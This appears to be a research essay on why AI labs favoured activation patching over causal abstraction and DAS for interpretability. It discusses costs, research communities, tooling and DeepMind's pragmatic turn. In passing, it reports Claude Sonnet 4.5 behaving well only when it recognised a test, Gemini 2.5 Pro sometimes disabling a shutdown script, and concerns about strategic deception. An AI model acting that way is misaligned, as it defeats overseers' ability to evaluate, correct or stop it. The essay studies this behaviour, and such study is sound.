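Citations are a poor guide to how much the labs use causal abstraction. Ameisen and colleagues discuss DAS in a paper whose experiments rely on other methods, and a team could use a rotation to find a subspace without calling it DAS. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, has whole chapters on extracting features and finding circuits, but causal abstraction has its own heading only in an appendix on mathematical foundations. This suggests that people working on AI safety regard causal abstraction more as background theory than as an everyday tool.

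### People and money

The Stanford group has been in contact with leading researchers at two frontier labs for years. Geiger wrote the *Open Problems* paper with Nanda, Lindsey and many others, and had worked with Nanda on a 2023 study of how language models represent sentiment. But a joint paper on open problems doesn't show that the lab researchers used the group's methods in their own work.

Researchers also moved between plain patching and causal abstraction, and some used both. Aryaman Arora co-wrote the 2023 paper on path patching with Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill before leading the work on *CausalGym*. Alexandre Variengien, who helped trace the Mary and John circuit at Redwood Research, later used swaps in which the base, the source and the combined prediction each have a different answer. He and Wu cite that work as one of the models for their own test.

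The people Anthropic thanks in *Circuit Tracing* for comments on a draft include Yonatan Belinkov, who worked on causal mediation analysis and causal tracing, and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the Mary and John study. Nanda and János Kramár from Google DeepMind and Leo Gao from OpenAI are also listed. None of the DAS paper's five Stanford authors is. One set of reviewers is weak evidence, but the list is consistent with a method that owes more to features and patching than to tests of stated algorithms.

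The best-documented move from the group into industry is Geiger's own, to Goodfire. It put one of the inventors of DAS at a company that works with the frontier labs. Goodfire researchers took part in the attribution-graph project, and Goodfire's Tom McGrath wrote an overview of interpretability methods for the project with Lindsey and Nanda. But Goodfire doesn't train frontier models, so Geiger's job there isn't evidence that a frontier lab adopted DAS.

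Labs have also hired people who study the same questions with other tools. Subhash Kantamneni worked with Max Tegmark on how language models add numbers, a study that Ameisen and colleagues compare with their own results on Haiku. A year later he was a lead author on Anthropic's paper about natural language autoencoders, a method Kit Fraser-Taliente invented while on Anthropic's fellowship programme.

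The DAS paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, Meta AI, Amazon and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Meta and Amazon both develop large models, but a research grant doesn't commit either company to using the results.

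## Why did patching spread further than causal abstraction?

Patching was bound to be at least as common as causal abstraction, because every interchange intervention includes an activation patch. But that doesn't explain why labs that often used patching rarely went on to score an algorithm's predictions or train a rotation with DAS.

Lab researchers have seldom explained their choice of method. DeepMind's Chinchilla team said why it preferred its own method to DAS, and Anthropic's attribution graphs team said why it wanted a method that doesn't need a specified task. Beyond that, we mostly have to infer the reasons from who used which method, and when.

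Timing only partly explains why patching spread further. The mediation study by Vig and colleagues and the first interchange interventions both date from April 2020, so researchers could test a model against a stated algorithm as early as they could use plain patching. Only DAS came later, in March 2023, when causal tracing and path patching already had users.

### The algorithm has to come first

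DAS needs a hypothesised algorithm, and pairs of inputs for which that algorithm gives a definite answer after a swap. Labs often look for behaviour nobody has thought of, so they have no algorithm to test. If this held DAS back, we would expect labs to prefer methods that work without a hypothesis, and causal abstraction to do best in fields that already have theories to test.

Anthropic put years of work into sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, which researchers can use before they have an explanation in mind. Causal abstraction has done well in linguistics, where decades of theory supply hypotheses to test. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites work by Geiger and others when it argues that language models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences.

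Geiger presents the same requirement as an advantage. He concludes in his lecture slides that supervised interpretability is "powerful and effective" and that well-designed counterfactuals are essential for uncovering complex algorithms. That may be right, but it's little help to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Knowing which variable to look for may not be enough reason to use causal abstraction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a problem Anthropic met while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Sonnet had become better at recognizing tests, and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, which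 raised the rate to about 8%.

Here the researchers knew that the variable they wanted was whether the model thinks it is being tested. But to train DAS on Sonnet's behaviour, they would have needed to know what Sonnet would do if it believed the situation was real, which is what the audit was meant to find out. If they had trained on a guess of "misbehave", gradient descent could have found any direction that makes Sonnet misbehave. They could instead have trained DAS on the model's answer to "is this a test?", but a direction that changes this answer might not change anything else. This is an inference, since neither lab discusses DAS in this context. Google DeepMind does make a similar point about steering, saying it would be fine to tune a vector until it suppresses the awareness, but not to tune it towards a higher rate of misalignment.

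The lack of a known algorithm can't be the only reason researchers left causal abstraction aside, because some did so even when they had one. Algorithms for addition are well known, and researchers can generate as many problems as they like. Yet when Ameisen and colleagues studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on features rather than testing how well a stated algorithm matched the model. They already had the features, so they may have seen no reason to start again with another method.

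### What the runs cost

DAS also takes more computation than patching. For example, a 32-layer model running on 20-token prompts has 640 combinations of layer and position. Suppose researchers use 1,000 pairs of prompts and DAS goes through them five times. Each forward or backward run through the model counts as one pass. Pass counts are rough here because a swap at a late layer doesn't require a complete run.

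| Procedure | Passes |
|---|---|
| Patching one location | 3,000 |
| Attribution patching, all 640 locations | 3,000 |
| Patching all 640 locations | 642,000 |
| DAS at one location | 15,000 |
| DAS at all 640 locations | 9,600,000 |

For each pair, patching one location takes a source run, a base run and an altered run. DAS takes a source run, an altered run and a backward pass, and repeats all three in each of the five training rounds.

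At a single location, DAS takes only five times as much compute as patching on the same pairs. But when researchers don't know where to look, a complete DAS search takes 15 times as many passes as a complete patching sweep and 3,200 times as many as an attribution sweep. Researchers can patch first and run DAS only where patching has an effect, although this may miss a variable whose effect disappears when they swap the whole vector.

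The rotation itself is not very large. For activation vectors of $d$ numbers, the matrix has $d^2$ entries, but they can't all vary freely. The first direction must have length 1, which is one constraint. The second must have length 1 and be at right angles to the first, which makes two constraints, and so on up to $d$. That leaves

$$d^2 - \frac{d(d+1)}{2} = \frac{d(d-1)}{2}$$

free parameters. With a width of 4,096, this is about 8.4 million, and researchers who learn only a few directions need far fewer.

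SAEs need far more compute than DAS, but they spread anyway. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggest 200,000 training steps as a reasonable default, with 2,048 or 4,096 activation vectors per step, for a total of 410 to 819 million vectors. Collecting them from 20-token prompts would take 20 to 41 million forward passes, not counting the SAE's own training. At a width of 4,096, a dictionary of 131,072 features, the size in Anthropic's examples, would have more than a billion weights, about 128 times as many as the free parameters in a full DAS rotation.

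The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because researchers can use a trained SAE for any number of later questions, whereas a DAS rotation isolates only the variables in one algorithm. By these counts, complete DAS searches for two to four separate variables would take as many passes as collecting the SAE's training data. But a lab with enough compute to train SAEs certainly has enough to run DAS at a few promising locations.

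University researchers have published most of the work that uses DAS, even though some of them found a full search infeasible on larger models. If computation were the main obstacle, the richest organizations should use DAS most, so this is also evidence against that explanation.

The extra time DAS takes researchers is a more plausible explanation. Google DeepMind warns in a footnote that every extra layer of complexity adds settings to choose, code to write and places for bugs, and that this matters more on frontier models, where experiments are slow. It concludes, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." The footnote isn't about DAS, but the warning applies because DAS requires researchers to choose a learning rate, subspace size and random starting point, which a plain patch doesn't have.

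### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that two communities studied the insides of language models in parallel. One grew out of natural language processing (NLP) and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other began with work on image models by Chris Olah and others at OpenAI, moved to language models in 2021, and attracted people who worried that AI might be an existential risk. The second group called its work mechanistic interpretability.

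Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, the coloured overlays that show which pixels influenced an image classifier. The word marked a real difference in computer vision, but NLP researchers were already studying neurons, attention and internal representations, so in NLP it distinguished groups of researchers more than their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore separate the word's technical meanings from its cultural ones. The narrowest technical meaning requires a causal claim about a network's internals, while the cultural meanings refer to who did the work.

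The communities published in different places. Until mid-2023, most of the newer community's work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members opposed publishing at all because they feared the results would speed up dangerous AI. Popular introductions to the field often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, which came after the first papers on causal abstraction in neural networks. NLP researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing their methods.

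Interchange interventions started on the NLP side, at BlackboxNLP in 2020. The divide probably doesn't explain why causal abstraction spread less, because the mediation study by Vig and colleagues also came from NLP, and its method, activation patching, crossed over. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to the study that introduced causal tracing, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it on neural networks two years earlier.

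That mistake suggests how the divide could have favoured patching without blocking everything else. Someone can learn from a blog post how to copy an activation, or think of it independently. They are much less likely to come up with the definition of constructive abstraction on their own, or to learn it from a community that didn't read the papers. This is an inference, but it would explain why patching spread while the theory mostly didn't.

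According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some supporters of causal abstraction also wanted to reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that follow the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field wouldn't meet this definition, including the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what came next. The original account of these heads explained only one step in a longer process. By late 2024, few researchers had adopted the stricter definition.

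The field was small enough for a few people's habits to matter. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them on its own team. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's promising results with SAEs in 2023 prompted a burst of follow-up work. No comparable lab prompted a similar burst of work on DAS.

But the divide can't explain much after 2023. Geiger and Nanda helped organize a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite *CausalGym*, which Potts co-wrote, as work by academics connected to the mechanistic interpretability community. In August 2025, Potts published *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic had organized for academic and industry researchers.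 Google DeepMind thanks Potts as one of the people who had made some of its arguments earlier. By then, lab researchers knew about the Stanford group's methods and still mostly used others.

Contact with the Stanford group didn't end the wider separation between the labs and academic fields. Futrell and Mahowald describe an "estrangement" between much of the community that builds language models and the fields of linguistics, cognitive science and NLP. They attribute it partly to a belief that no theory people could understand would explain complex behaviour. That belief may be why some developers ignore linguistics, but it probably isn't why an interpretability team would avoid DAS, since its members chose to look for explanations.

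### Tools and teaching

Many people entering AI safety learned patching with TransformerLens, which newcomers had been using for about two years by the time DAS had a well-packaged general tool. That tool was pyvene, which the Stanford group released in 2024. It supports plain swaps as well as trainable ones such as DAS, and it works directly on ordinary models written in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks.

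This could easily have influenced what students tried first, but it's a poor explanation of what labs did. DeepMind's team wrote its own code for Chinchilla, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda ran DAS in 2023, before pyvene existed. Adding DAS to code that already overwrites activations takes only a rotation and a training loop, which is much less work than adapting any tool to a frontier model.

Low demand may also explain why the software labs already used didn't include DAS. If several labs had wanted to run DAS every week, someone would probably have added it. To show that software made a difference, we would need to find that researchers took up DAS after pyvene made it easier, and that similar researchers without access to pyvene did so less often. Counting the papers that use each library wouldn't be enough, because people choose a library for the method they already want.

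### Did the doubts come early enough?

Patching had spread before DAS existed, so its early lead can't have come from doubts about DAS. The paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on interpretability illusions came out in late 2023, followed by the CausalGym control in 2024, the theorem about arbitrary mappings in 2025 and parasite features in 2026. Only the 2023 paper could have influenced how labs first responded to DAS.

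The Chinchilla study is the best evidence that doubts about DAS mattered. Its team worked at a frontier lab and had a use for DAS, but four months after the DAS paper, they gave the risk of misleading solutions as a reason for not using it. This was one team's decision about one project. However, Nanda, who co-wrote the study, led an influential group, so the doubt may have reached many more people than the paper did. There is no direct evidence of how many people it deterred.

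Doubts alone didn't stop labs from using SAEs. In April 2024, Anthropic discussed a finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions significantly more than random errors of the same size did. This suggested that SAEs might systematically miss something the model uses. Anthropic's researchers proposed possible explanations and kept developing SAEs.

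Google DeepMind eventually made SAEs a lower priority, mainly because they disappointed in practice. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. If labs judge methods by practical results, the flaws critics found in DAS may have mattered less than the fact that nobody had shown a lab what it could do that simpler methods couldn't.

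### The pragmatic turn

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its goal. Its leader, Nanda, had already moved away from that hope by July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. The team now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to measure its progress on what it calls proxy tasks. These are tasks researchers can test on today's models that should indicate progress on a larger problem. One example is finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

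Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. Models now show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, including signs of scheming and awareness of being tested. Progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant errors. And when researchers disrupt one component of a model, others can compensate, which makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret. This last problem affects patching as much as it affects DAS.

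The team recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, such as prompting, steering, probes or reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and trying something more complicated only when these fail. In one of its investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

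This change came too late to explain what happened between 2020 and 2024. The labs hadn't taken up DAS even when full reverse-engineering was still the goal, which is when a precise definition of implementing an algorithm should have been most attractive. Not all of OpenAI's interpretability researchers made this change. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks and cites his team's work on sparse circuits as progress. But that work doesn't test a stated algorithm either, so ambitious goals evidently aren't enough to lead researchers to causal abstraction.

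The new approach does make DeepMind less likely to adopt DAS now. The team doesn't consider small models such as GPT-2 Small good places to explore, because findings from them may not carry over to frontier models, and much of the evidence for and against DAS comes from models of that size. The team also prefers simple methods, so it would try most other methods before DAS.

In one respect, though, the team's standard is close to that of causal abstraction. Google DeepMind says that a proxy task can be as simple as using a hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do, then checking the prediction. In its example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. Interchange interventions apply the same test more strictly, to every pair of inputs.

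The Sonnet audit shows where the stricter version could help. Google DeepMind notes that a vector meant to represent awareness of being tested might also contain something related to misalignment, which could itself cause the bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One way would be to list situations where awareness of a test should make no difference, and predict that subtracting the vector won't change the model's behaviour there. Multi-task DAS similarly trains on swaps that should not change the answer.

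In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that asking how research will have an impact within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin, he wrote, could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another reader answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that reducing a risk doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers.

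Google DeepMind accepts part of the first objection. Its researchers disagree about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but they want some of the field to keep doing it. They argue that most interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next person to join would do more good on a practical problem. They admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

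Gao replies more directly that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going wrong in a model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a later post, takes a position in between, arguing that each camp gets at something important and misses something. The objection most relevant to causal abstraction is that a proxy task can stop tracking the real problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly says it should lie. Such a detector would pass the test but miss strategic deception. An explanation of how the model decides to lie might reveal this failure, but only if researchers had tested that explanation properly, and for most lies they have no candidate algorithm to test.

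### Did the idea spread under another name?

The labs may also have adopted causal abstraction but call it patching. If the two names for the swap mean the same thing, the idea is already widely used.

Geiger classifies the work differently in his lecture slides. He lists the gender bias study, causal tracing and the main papers on circuits under causal mediation, and has a separate list for causal abstraction. The second list is mostly work by his collaborators and other academics, so by his classification the labs adopted causal mediation.

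Lab researchers sometimes use swaps to test predictions that distinguish one process from another, as DeepMind's team did when it relabelled the options in Chinchilla's multiple-choice questions. In its April 2024 updates, Anthropic also recommended a study by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt that makes good use of such predictions. In the study, a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If researchers exchange the activations at "France" and "Thailand", the model behaves as if Bob lived in Paris.

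Feng and Steinhardt then copied activations between unrelated contexts. The swaps still worked, which suggests that the model links France to something like "the first person named" rather than to Alice herself. Anthropic's reviewers connected this to their own unpublished observation that some neurons respond to the first named entity in a text, whatever the name. They followed and valued this kind of reasoning without the definition of constructive abstraction or a trained rotation.

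So the rival reading is partly right. The operation spread widely, and the habit of designing a swap to distinguish between two explanations spread to some extent. There is much less evidence that labs adopted the practice of writing down a full algorithm and reporting how often it predicts the output.

### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is the requirement for an algorithm and labelled swaps. It fits the labs' investment in SAEs, the Sonnet audit and the success of causal abstraction in linguistics, and researchers at Anthropic cite the requirement as a reason for building something else. The second best-supported explanation is the extra work and complexity of DAS. Google DeepMind says that complexity discourages people, though not about DAS specifically.

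The separation between research communities probably explains much of why patching became the standard technique before 2023, but little of what has happened since. Doubts about validity are a weaker explanation. The testimony for them is the most direct for any explanation, but it comes from a single team. Software may have influenced students more than labs. The pragmatic turn came after patching had already spread further, so it can help explain only why that lead has lasted. Compute requirements are the least supported explanation, given what the labs spent on SAEs.

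Some of these explanations make the same predictions, so the current evidence can't distinguish them. Linguists have theories ready to test, but they are also the Stanford group's closest academic neighbours, so their interest in causal abstraction fits both the algorithm explanation and the community explanation. The effects of community, software and the example set by leading labs are also hard to separate, because the people who wrote the popular tools also wrote the tutorials, and some of them worked at the labs. Since 2025, a lab that steers a model with a simple vector might do so because it has no algorithm to test or because it prefers simple methods on principle.

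AI agents may soon provide a better test. Google DeepMind reports that agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations. If they can also propose algorithms and write the matching pairs of prompts, the main labor in causal abstraction will fall sharply. Labs should then use the method more if that labor held them back. If they don't, habit, doubts about DAS or a lack of interest in algorithms would become more likely explanations.
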